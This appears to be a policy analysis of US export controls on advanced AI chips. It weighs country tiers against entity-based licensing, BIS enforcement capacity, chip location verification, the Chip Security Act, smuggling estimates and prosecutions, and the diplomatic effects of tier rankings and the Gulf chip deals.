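BIS rarely visits a buyer before goods leave. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, but only 54 took place before shipment, or about one for every 565 applications. Officers stationed abroad carried out 88% of the checks. If there were 25 of them, they averaged about 65 checks each.

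Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) also reports that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, although its work on China and Russia had grown considerably.

### How many decisions would entity-by-entity licensing need?

Which design a regulator can enforce depends mostly on which users BIS would have to judge. BIS expected about 800 additional submissions a year from the whole diffusion framework and about 100 from the H200 rule, so a rough estimate for large chip purchases abroad is 1,000 decisions a year. If each of those buyers rents chips to ten companies, BIS would have 10,000 more organisations to judge. A frontier model might have 100,000 business customers. Ten companies per buyer and 100,000 customers are assumptions, chosen to show the scale.

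Suppose also that BIS reviews each organisation once a year, that a review takes one official a working week, and that an official has time for 40 a year after leave, training and other duties.

| Organisations to judge | Decisions per year | Officials needed | Compared with all BIS applications in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large chip buyers | 1,000 | 25 | 3% |
| Companies renting chips from them | 10,000 | 250 | 33% |
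| Business customers of one frontier model | 100,000 | 2,500 | 328% |

BIS could manage judging the chip buyers, which would take 25 officials, about two-thirds of the 38 additional engineers and technical experts it has requested to support licensing and enforcement. Judging the renters would take nearly as many people as the whole enforcement unit has now. Judging the model's customers would take more than twice as many officials as BIS wants for the entire agency.

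The result depends on how long each review takes. If a review took one official a day, BIS could judge the 100,000 customers with 500 people, but a day is hardly enough to trace owners through three countries. If a review took four weeks, BIS would need 100 officials for the chip buyers alone. The estimate also leaves out the other departments that vote on validated end users and review many licence applications.

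Site visits would limit enforcement more than paperwork would. Visiting each of the 1,000 chip buyers once a year would use more than 60% of the checks that officers abroad now make, and those officers must also monitor aircraft parts, machine tools and every other controlled product. With 65 officers working at the same pace, BIS could make about 4,200 checks a year.

A regulator can therefore practically assess each entity that buys chips, because a fairly small number of organisations buy them in bulk. Assessing each entity that uses models remotely is impractical unless the AI companies do most of the assessing themselves.

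### Help from host governments, cloud providers and registers

Host governments could supply some of the missing inspectors. A Malaysian official can visit a data centre in Johor every month at far less cost than an American inspector who has to fly in. BIS reports that new trade agreements require several countries to align their controls with American ones and coordinate on enforcement.

A government that has worked to attract a data centre may not want to find a Chinese customer in it. Inspectors can also count chips more easily than they can identify users, which requires the operator's customer records. Even when an inspection produces evidence, officials may be slow to act on it, as the 17 months between the Megaspeed inspection and the company's listing showed.

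Physical checks find problems. The State Department monitors exported weapons through its Blue Lantern programme, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that less than a third of the cases closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable. Even a rate somewhat below a third would be high for ordinary trade, though officials may pick cases that already look suspicious.

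Cloud providers are better placed to judge customers because they can see who pays, how much computing power an account uses and how that use changes. They can therefore help check both who owns a customer and how it behaves. The November 2026 rule relies heavily on them. But a provider loses revenue when it turns a customer away, and it may not be able to see customers who come through a reseller.

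Outside audits could reduce the conflict of interest at a manageable cost. If providers screened the 10,000 renters in the estimate, BIS could re-examine a random 5%, or 500 cases a year, with about 13 officials. Providers would have more reason to screen every renter carefully because they wouldn't know which files BIS would check.

Ownership registers would help most with the headquarters test and the suspended Affiliates Rule. To be useful, a register has to list the people who ultimately control a company, record changes quickly and be open to foreign sellers. If it lists only direct shareholders, an exporter who looks up a Singaporean firm may find a holding company in another country and have to search again there. A good register would save honest firms time, but it wouldn't stop an owner from registering a relative in their place.

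### Chips that report their location

A location check tests whether a chip is still near its approved address. In the timing method that BIS suggested under the diffusion framework, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so another machine can't reply in its place, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200 km per millisecond. Since the message has to go there and back, the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of total delay:

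maximum distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than the cable allows.

A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little, because a busy network in Singapore could also cause a 30-millisecond delay. The 800 km circle also includes Kuala Lumpur, so the operator would need more servers to tell the two cities apart. If a chip never replies, someone may have smuggled it, disconnected it for security reasons or thrown it away.

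*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds that location verification could work through software alone and fairly cheaply. It suggests combining the checks with a central register of chips. CSET's more cautious *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) concludes that timing checks backed by physical inspections are the best option and would produce useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET wants a single body to track where each chip should be, to avoid gaps when chips change hands.

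The method has had little testing in public. CSET recommends a trial period, during which companies could choose their own methods, before BIS requires any particular one. US authorities have tried a cruder approach. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that they had hidden tracking devices in selected shipments that looked likely to end up in China. This approach can't track shipments that officials don't suspect.

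The chip industry has reportedly given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track chips. Foster cosponsors the bill that would require tracking, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

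The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location feature could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The seriousness of the risk depends on the design, because a feature that only answers timed messages gives an attacker less to exploit than one that lets an outsider switch the chip off.

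Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the more important objection for choosing between country and entity rules, which is that a chip's location does not show who controls it or how it is used. A chip in Singapore may serve an American company's local customers, or it may belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks therefore help enforce destination rules but do almost nothing to enforce ownership or conduct rules.

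They could still make country rules less severe. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that BIS must now choose between broad restrictions and large-scale diversion. If BIS could confirm that chips had stayed in Malaysia, it would have less reason to require a licence for every large purchase there.

### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced chips to use some method of detecting diversion. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026. By July, congressional leaders planned to attach it to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

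By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had produced its own. Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The Chip Security Act was still part of the negotiations on 18 November, and the final text was due in December.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, which could be periodic site inspections instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is practical, since an operator who knows that inspectors come every March can borrow servers to replace the missing ones during the visit.

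### The case for country rules

Country rules suit an agency of BIS's size. One decision about a country covers every buyer in it, and a seller can apply the rule without investigating anyone. Companies also know which rules apply to them before they sign a contract. A single firm is unlikely to win an exemption by lobbying, because BIS would have to change the rule for the firm's competitors too.

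The best argument against country rules is that an address is easy to check because it reveals little about who will use the chips. BIS can require a licence for risky places, as it now does for five countries, but officials then have to examine individual buyers, so the rule saves much less work. A country rule is easy to administer only if it allows or refuses all exports to a country without reviewing each buyer.

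Lobbying doesn't disappear either, since governments can ask for better treatment. In a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that BIS had changed the export status of the United Arab Emirates and so given G42, an Emirati AI company, access to advanced chips without a licence. She pointed out that Emirati officials and companies had earlier invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency businesses. The order of events doesn't prove that the investments influenced the decision. But if a country's status can be worth billions of dollars to one company, that company has a strong reason to ask its government to lobby for it.

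### The case for entity rules

Entity rules let BIS act on what it knows about one company without restricting others in the same country. The listing of Megaspeed, for example, did not restrict Singaporean universities. BIS can also improve entity rules with experience. If an operator fails an inspection, BIS can withdraw the operator's approval the same month. Under a country rule, BIS would have to either ignore the failure or penalise the whole country.

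That advantage exists only if BIS keeps its judgements up to date, and recently it often hasn't. BIS added 465 entries to the Entity List in 2023 and 142 in 2025. According to Warren's letter, it added none between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026. The letter also cites a Reuters report that the government had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. A seller who relied on the list during those months would have treated those companies as acceptable. Country rules also go out of date, but more slowly.

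Case-by-case decisions are also open to favouritism. Several firms told CSIS that they had hired lawyers with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. Small firms are less able to afford such lawyers. Officials can also favour one company by delaying a competitor's application, and the competitor has no refusal to challenge while it waits.

Even without favouritism, the results can depend heavily on who is in office. According to BIS's annual report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, or about 525 a year, most of them for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. In the last nine months of 2025, BIS granted 16, an annual rate of about 21. BIS describes the drop as the end of "rubber-stamping", and it may be right, but a company planning a data centre can't predict such a change from the text of the regulations.

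Written criteria, deadlines and votes by several departments all make favours harder to arrange. CSIS also recommends that an outside body monitor how long each stage takes, which it could do without seeing applications' confidential contents. Congress took a step in this direction in 2025 by requiring yearly reports on end-use checks and on licence applications that involve listed companies (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, 2025). Most data-centre operators are not on any list, however, so the reports would not necessarily reveal it if BIS took eight months over one Malaysian operator's application and two months over its rival's.

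## How does each design change the incentive to evade?

Every access rule gives the buyers it shuts out a reason to look for a way around it, and the cheapest way depends on what the rule checks. In a simple model, evasion pays when:

V > C + pF

V is how much more access is worth to the buyer than its best lawful alternative. C is the extra cost of the detour, p is the chance of getting caught, and F is the penalty, including any chips the authorities seize.

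Suppose a Chinese company wants 1,000 restricted chips. Access is worth $20 million to it, and the penalty is $50 million. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Design | Detour | Cost (C) | Chance of getting caught (p) | Expected penalty (pF) | Total | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country tiers | Strictly policed country | $6m | 30% | $15m | $21m | No |
| Country tiers | Loosely policed country | $8m | 5% | $2.5m | $10.5m | Yes |
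| Entity List | New, unlisted company | $3m | 10% | $5m | $8m | Yes |
| Approval in advance | New company that applies | $12m | 20% | $10m | $22m | No |
| Headquarters test | Hidden Chinese owner | $4m | 15% | $7.5m | $11.5m | Yes |
| Headquarters test | Genuine sale of the majority stake | $15m | None, because it is lawful | $0 | $15m | Yes |

Under country tiers, buyers turn to the least policed country that the rule still permits. To close that route, officials would have to raise the chance of catching a smuggler there from 5% to 24%. Buyers would then try the next country where the chance was still 5%.

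Under the Entity List, the cheapest way to evade the rules is through a new company, because it has no record and loses almost nothing if BIS lists it later. An approved company has more to lose. For example, if its approval is worth $500 million in future profits, a 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $25 million, which is more than the diversion is worth.

The headquarters test encourages companies to change their owners or move their headquarters. A genuine sale is lawful and may serve the rule's purpose, since the Chinese owner gives up control. Hiding the ownership costs the owner less than a sale and lets them keep control.

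V also depends on what else the buyer can lawfully get. If the company could get $14 million of the value by renting similar chips abroad, smuggling would add only $6 million, and none of the detours in the table would be profitable. Closing a lawful route therefore makes smuggling more attractive, unless officials also catch more smugglers.

### Who bears the risk?

The model treats the buyer and its intermediaries as one party, but they face very different risks. Epoch AI, an AI research group, reports in its smuggling estimate, *Diversion and resale* (2026), that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China. The penalty therefore falls mostly on intermediaries within reach of US law or a cooperating government, and they charge for the risk.

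Epoch AI lists one seller whose chips cost about $50 million from the manufacturer and sold for $103 million in China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that each of several documented cases from 2024 could have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. A chance of about 27% of paying a $200 million penalty would, on average, wipe out the seller's $53 million margin, ignoring other costs and the risk of prison.

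The actual chance was probably lower, because many people who are detected never pay a fine. Epoch AI's central guess is that journalists and investigators have detected about 25% of diverted computing power, though it considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

CNAS (2023) first guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. Its 2025 report put the total for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

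CNAS reached the later figure by simulating two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large numbers of chips directly from manufacturers and re-export some of them. CNAS based the number of companies and their order sizes on news reports where it could, then ran the model many times with different values.

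CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a plausible range of 1% to 40%.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's total computing power, and the 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI adjusts this total upwards for undetected smuggling and downwards for allegations that may be false and chips that may not have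 arrived, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the estimated volume each one handles, which gives a median of about 700,000.

A third estimate, by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, has a median of 452,000 H100 equivalents. The three estimates are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because they share assumptions. Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its method for counting sellers from CNAS.

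Epoch AI's list of allegations also depends heavily on two cases, which together make up nearly 90% of the total. Servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro account for about 141,000 H100 equivalents, and the Singaporean company Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000. The Megaspeed figure comes from the gap between the roughly 136,000 chips the company had imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may not be in China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went there.

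### What have US prosecutors charged?

The largest case began in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the company posed as the final user and passed many of the servers on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

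One of the three defendants, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The article says the manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro. In December prosecutors added another defendant, a Chinese citizen. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that his companies hid that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro case as separate, so its list may count some chips twice.

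| Case | Quantity | Countries on the route | Intermediary | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | About $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Taiwan and elsewhere in Southeast Asia | Company posing as the final user, with brokers | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
| EarthMade, California | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Small American technology company | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
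| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million, including attempts | Hong Kong, among others | American trading company | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 chips, plus later attempts | Malaysia and Thailand | Front company | Four people arrested in November 2025 |
| Georgia case | Chips worth millions of dollars, attempted | Thailand | American buyers and a Thai company | Three people charged in March 2026 |

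Apart from the guilty pleas, these are allegations. The quantities also measure different things. CyberScoop reports that Hao Global exported or tried to export more than 7,000 chips, which the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values at $160 million or more. Epoch AI, citing the plea agreement, counts only 1,776 of them, about a quarter, as having reached China.

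The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) says the owner of EarthMade used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million in about ten months of 2024. A bank or supplier might have questioned why shipping companies were paying for so many servers, even if the ownership records revealed nothing.

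Enforcement stopped some shipments. In the Florida case, 400 chips reached China in two shipments before the authorities disrupted the next two (Fortune, 2025). The Justice Department's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring* describes the Georgia case. Nvidia told the trade publication CRN that the buyers in that case had failed its customer checks and received no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). An attempt that ended without a delivery is some evidence that Nvidia's checks sometimes work, though Nvidia has an interest in saying that they do.

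### Do smugglers take the detours the model predicts?

The evidence on country tiers fits fairly well. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand appear repeatedly in the cases, and ordinary companies there could then buy advanced chips without waiting for a US licence. But prosecutors can charge only the schemes they find, so the cases may overstate the role of countries that US investigators already watch.

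The cases also involve purchases in the United States, a permitted country that the tiers leave out. Neither a destination rule nor the headquarters test requires a licence for a sale from one American address to another. EarthMade, Hao Global and Janford Realtor were all American companies. In charges related to the Hao Global case, prosecutors allege that intermediaries falsely claimed chips were for American customers or for countries where no licence was needed. Stricter tiers for foreign countries would not have stopped these first purchases, although they could have made it harder to export the chips.

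New and unlisted companies also appear, as the model predicts for entity rules. Megaspeed was founded in 2023, had imported at least $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware by November 2025, and was added to the Entity List only a year later. In Hong Kong, traders replaced sanctioned companies with new ones. These cases don't show that the Entity List caused people to form the new companies, because a smuggler would also want a company with a clean record under a country rule.

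A listed company can also get around the controls through an older subsidiary. BIS listed the Chinese technology group Inspur in March 2023, but its unlisted subsidiary Haucore was still receiving chipmaking equipment from Western companies, including one in California, in the summer of 2024, according to procurement records that Kharon reviewed. Haucore had sold a component to an institute within China's nuclear weapons complex in 2021. The Affiliates Rule, now suspended, would have covered Haucore if Inspur owned at least half of it.

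There is much less evidence that companies have changed their ownership or headquarters to pass the headquarters test. The main prosecutions involve falsely declared final users rather than companies that sold shares or moved. This may be because other ways around the rules were cheaper, or because hidden owners are hard to find, so successful evasion would rarely become public.

A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Whether this was legal depends on the chips, the dates and the final users. A US headquarters has been more useful since November 2026, because companies that have one can avoid the licence requirement for the five high-risk countries. A company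 with a Chinese ultimate parent would still fail the headquarters test, so the incentive to evade is strongest for owners who can hide the parent or keep their stakes below a majority.

### How large is lawful avoidance?

A company can also get around the rule legally by changing what it buys or where it uses those purchases, and still obtain much of what the rule was meant to deny.

Nvidia's H20 is the best-measured example. The company designed this chip for China so that it would comply with earlier US controls. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence. Epoch AI estimates their computing power at about 220,000 H100 equivalents, or a third of its median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025.

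The licence requirement is also a rough test of the model, because it removed a lawful alternative and so should have made smuggling more attractive. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips reached China between April and July 2025. When the US government lifted the H20 restriction in July, grey-market demand appeared to fall. The model predicts both changes. But Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips were also becoming available that spring, which would have raised demand anyway, and the Super Micro scheme had begun long before the restriction.

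Renting chips abroad was the other main lawful route. Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that Chinese technology companies increasingly used data centres in Southeast Asia to train new models. Before November 2026, US rules generally allowed this if the work had no prohibited military use and the customer was not under sanctions.

The headquarters test made it a violation to sell 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence, but the subsidiary could usually rent the same chips lawfully, in the same building, from a Malaysian owner.

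Nobody seems to have measured offshore rental as carefully as smuggling, and Epoch AI deliberately leaves it out of its estimate. Nvidia counted 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites alone, more than half of CNAS's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in 2024. The count suggests how much capacity offshore rental could provide, but it doesn't show who was renting the chips.

| Route | Legal status | Apparent size |
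|---|---|---|
| Smuggling chips into China | Illegal | About 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Buying H20s before April 2025 | Lawful | About 220,000 H100 equivalents |
| Renting chips abroad before November 2026 | Generally lawful | Unknown, but large enough for BIS to write a rule against it |

Smuggling continued even though renting was lawful, so renting must be a poor substitute for some buyers. A company may need to keep its data in China, or it may fear that a foreign data centre will cut it off. In the invented example, rental supplied 70% of the value. That figure is probably too high for these buyers but may be about right for others.

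The November rule should therefore increase the incentive to smuggle, particularly once the deadline for existing rental services passes in February 2027. Some customers will stay below the threshold instead. A company that wanted 10,000 H100s would need at least 14 unlinked data centres, each with up to 758 chips and no other customers from embargoed countries. That could work for running finished models, but it would be poorly suited to training a large one, which requires the chips to exchange data quickly. Other companies may hide behind resellers, use Chinese chips, apply to import H200s, or pay for access to American models, as the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent did.

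### What does a host government gain from policing chips?

The country where a detour takes place also has to decide whether to police its data centres. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that policing costs the government $30 million a year and drives away business worth $100 million. If the United States treats the country the same either way, policing costs the country $130 million and brings no direct gain. If a better tier is worth $400 million a year to the country's companies, policing pays once it raises the chance of getting that tier by more than 32.5 percentage points.

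The government therefore needs to believe that Washington will notice and respond to its efforts. The AI Diffusion Framework at least stated a reward, a higher cap, while the November 2026 rule relies more on threats.

When a whole country is penalised for diversion, its companies have a weaker incentive to prevent it than their government does. Suppose a country has 50 data-centre operators and 49 of them screen their customers well. If the other one diverts chips and Washington responds with a licence requirement for the whole country, all 50 have to apply. The honest operators have paid for screening and still need licences, and none of them can protect the country's status by being careful on its own. The collective penalty does give them a reason to press their government to find the offender.

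Singapore's record offers some support for both views. Its authorities charged three people with fraud in February 2025 over server transactions worth $390 million, which CNAS cites as suspected diversion. The charges came about six weeks after the framework put Singapore in the middle group and offered governments a higher cap. But because the charge was fraud, Singapore may have acted mainly to protect its reputation for honest trade, which it would want to do under any US rule. Singaporean officials also inspected a Megaspeed site with American officials that June.

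Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that exports and transshipments of American high-performance AI chips would need a Malaysian permit. BIS had dropped its plans to enforce the caps two months earlier, so Malaysia can't have acted to get a higher cap, although it may have hoped for better treatment under any later rules. A permit requirement is also weaker evidence of policing than arrests, because its effect depends on how often officials inspect shipments and punish violations.

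In November 2026 BIS named Singapore and Malaysia as diversion risks anyway. For companies from either country that had followed every rule, the new licence requirement works as a punishment for other people's offences.

It is harder to say whether BIS ignored real improvements. Most of the shipments in the public cases date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, before Malaysia introduced its permit and often before Singapore brought its charges. They show that both countries had a serious problem then, but are little help in judging whether the newer measures worked. If BIS tied removal from the list to steps it could check, such as regular joint inspections and prosecutions of local offenders, both governments would have a clearer reason to keep policing.

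## What does each design signal to allies and rivals?

When BIS named Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries as diversion risks in November 2026, their governments soon had to respond publicly. A week later BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Because that decision targeted particular firms, officials in the same countries could respond by promising to investigate those firms.

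A country tier is a public ranking, and each government can compare its place with its neighbours'. In January 2025 Polish officials could see that companies in Poland faced a cap on chip purchases while companies in Germany did not, although both countries belong to NATO. The comparison was awkward for Poland whatever reasons BIS gave. If BIS instead restricts a single firm, officials can say that the firm may have broken the rules and that relations between the two countries haven't changed.

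A headquarters test is harder to present as a judgement on one firm, because it treats every Chinese-owned company the same way.

| Design | Whom the public message is about | What a government can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Country tier | The government and its controls | A better tier |
| Headquarters test | Every company from one country | An exemption for its companies |
| Entity List | The listed company | Evidence, or the company's removal |
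| Approval in advance | The approved company | Approval for more of its companies |

### Reactions to the 2025 tiers

Partner countries criticised the AI Diffusion Framework for a lack of consultation, according to Bean's analysis for the think tank ORF America, *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*. India had particular reason to be confused, because the framework put it in the middle group in January 2025 and a month later the American and Indian leaders promised a roadmap for building AI infrastructure and data centres faster. Bean calls that promise "totally incongruent" with the framework, though it came from a new administration that had not written the caps.

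Harithas expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel bitterly slighted, because they had strongly supported US security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Greece and Portugal, two older NATO members, were also missing from the favoured group. He inferred that being an ally was not enough and that Washington also wanted partners to have re-export controls and enforcement like its own. But BIS gave only general reasons for choosing its partners, so an excluded government had to guess where it had fallen short.

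The middle tier was a demotion for some countries, such as Poland, but fairly good news for others, such as the United Arab Emirates. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any advanced chips, and the framework would have let them place small orders without one.

Harithas thought the lasting offence would come from BIS's aim of keeping the middle group of countries about a generation behind the frontier. Few of these countries were likely to train a leading model anyway, but a government that might accept being outcompeted could still resent a foreign agency for barring it from competing.

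### Did middle-tier countries turn to Chinese or open models?

Harithas predicted that these countries would take a "third way", reducing their dependence on both powers rather than simply joining China's side. They might pool money to design modest chips for particular industrial tasks, perhaps based on RISC-V, a chip architecture that anyone may use. They would also have a reason to build on open models, whose weights the framework left unrestricted. Many of the best open models were Chinese, so countries each acting for their own reasons could strengthen China's position.

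In his view, the American position would hold only while complying with US rules cost less than switching suppliers, alternative chips remained too inefficient, and China's own technology improved more slowly than Washington feared.

Some later evidence fits the prediction. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Chinese models have gained ground abroad since early 2025, but attributes this to lower prices and better capabilities. A software company in Jakarta would have had those reasons to choose a Chinese model even without the framework.

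Europe is also trying to depend less on American technology. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the European Commission has planned AI "gigafactories" and proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies. France, Germany and Italy were all in the framework's favoured group, so a low rank can't explain their support for such plans. They may worry about relying on a foreign supplier even when it treats them well.

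The middle-group governments with the most at stake have mostly asked for more American technology. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia negotiated large purchases. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament in December 2026 that his country had "no other choice" but to work with American companies if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry.

Harithas expected governments to accept the restrictions in public and look for alternatives in private, so these public statements don't refute him. Governments' spending over several years would be better evidence, especially the share of new data centres built around non-American chips. Even that could not test his argument about the tiers directly, because BIS dropped the caps four months after announcing them. He had also expected the Trump administration to keep and expand the framework.

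### The Gulf deals

The Trump administration offered deals to individual governments instead of publishing a ranking. Bean describes the agreements that followed the president's tour of the Middle East in May 2025. Nvidia would sell Blackwell chips to Humain, a Saudi start-up, and AMD announced a $10 billion collaboration with the same company. The UAE made a preliminary commitment to buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year through 2027. Some would go to the Emirati company G42, partly for a five-gigawatt site, and others to data centres run by Microsoft and Oracle.

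Even if all of these chips had been older H100s, one year's purchases would have been about ten times the framework's default cap for the UAE through 2027. But an approved company could have gone far beyond that cap, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. Harithas thought the UAE was well placed to get such approvals because it had already spent months negotiating over a partnership between Microsoft and G42.

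The licences that followed were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE to receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The companies were almost certainly Humain and G42, the main local buyers in the May deals. The Emirati company could therefore get at most 7% of the 500,000 chips the UAE had planned to buy each year.

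The public knows less about the security terms than about the quantities. Bean wrote in mid-2025 that he assumed the two governments had made some promises to limit Chinese access, but that what they had promised was unknown. According to the Fudan analysis, the UAE accepted US security and compliance conditions, including removing Huawei equipment. During the same period, the UAE promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years.

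The deals mixed the two designs. Governments negotiated the conditions, but the November licences covered only two companies, so G42's approval did not extend to other Emirati companies. BIS later improved the export status of the UAE itself, within about a year of the original deals. Senator Warren criticised that decision in July 2026.

The deals showed other governments that a low position was negotiable. Many countries could meet the condition of removing Huawei equipment, which has a plausible link to security, but almost none could invest $1.4 trillion. A government with less money could reasonably conclude that better enforcement alone would not earn it the same terms. Bean points out that negotiating and policing a separate agreement with each country would also take a great deal of BIS's time.

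The draft rule that BIS withdrew in March 2026 would have applied similar terms worldwide. According to press accounts summarised by Fudan University, purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received light treatment, while larger ones would have needed prior approval. If a single buyer wanted more than 200,000, its government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer would have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, objected that such broad licensing would make allies suspect that Washington wanted bargaining power rather than security.

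The same month, the Commerce Department tried a friendlier approach, inviting groups of companies led by American firms to propose complete export packages of chips, models, security tools and applications. Officials choose among the sellers, so they avoid ranking the buyers' governments. The Fudan paper still describes the programme as a way for Washington to decide who can build advanced AI, and buyers that want only the chips may agree.

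### Should "trusted partners" be countries or companies?

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did not distinguish between a French hospital and a Chinese military laboratory. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* presents this failure to separate allies from adversaries as the order's main significance. Leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large democracies, met in Évian-les-Bains, France, three days after the order.

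Around the opening dinner, several delegates spoke with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", according to three diplomatic sources cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One source said the partners could be countries or companies, so the delegates were still discussing which kind of partner would be assessed, as well as which partners would get the exemption.

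If the United States made France a trusted partner as a country, a small French hospital could use the models without first convincing US officials that it was careful, but so could a French company with poor security. If the United States instead approved individual companies, it could admit one French bank and refuse another, and could later drop the first without insulting the French government. That flexibility would suit the US government better than the French government, which would have no guarantee of access for its own agencies or for most French businesses.

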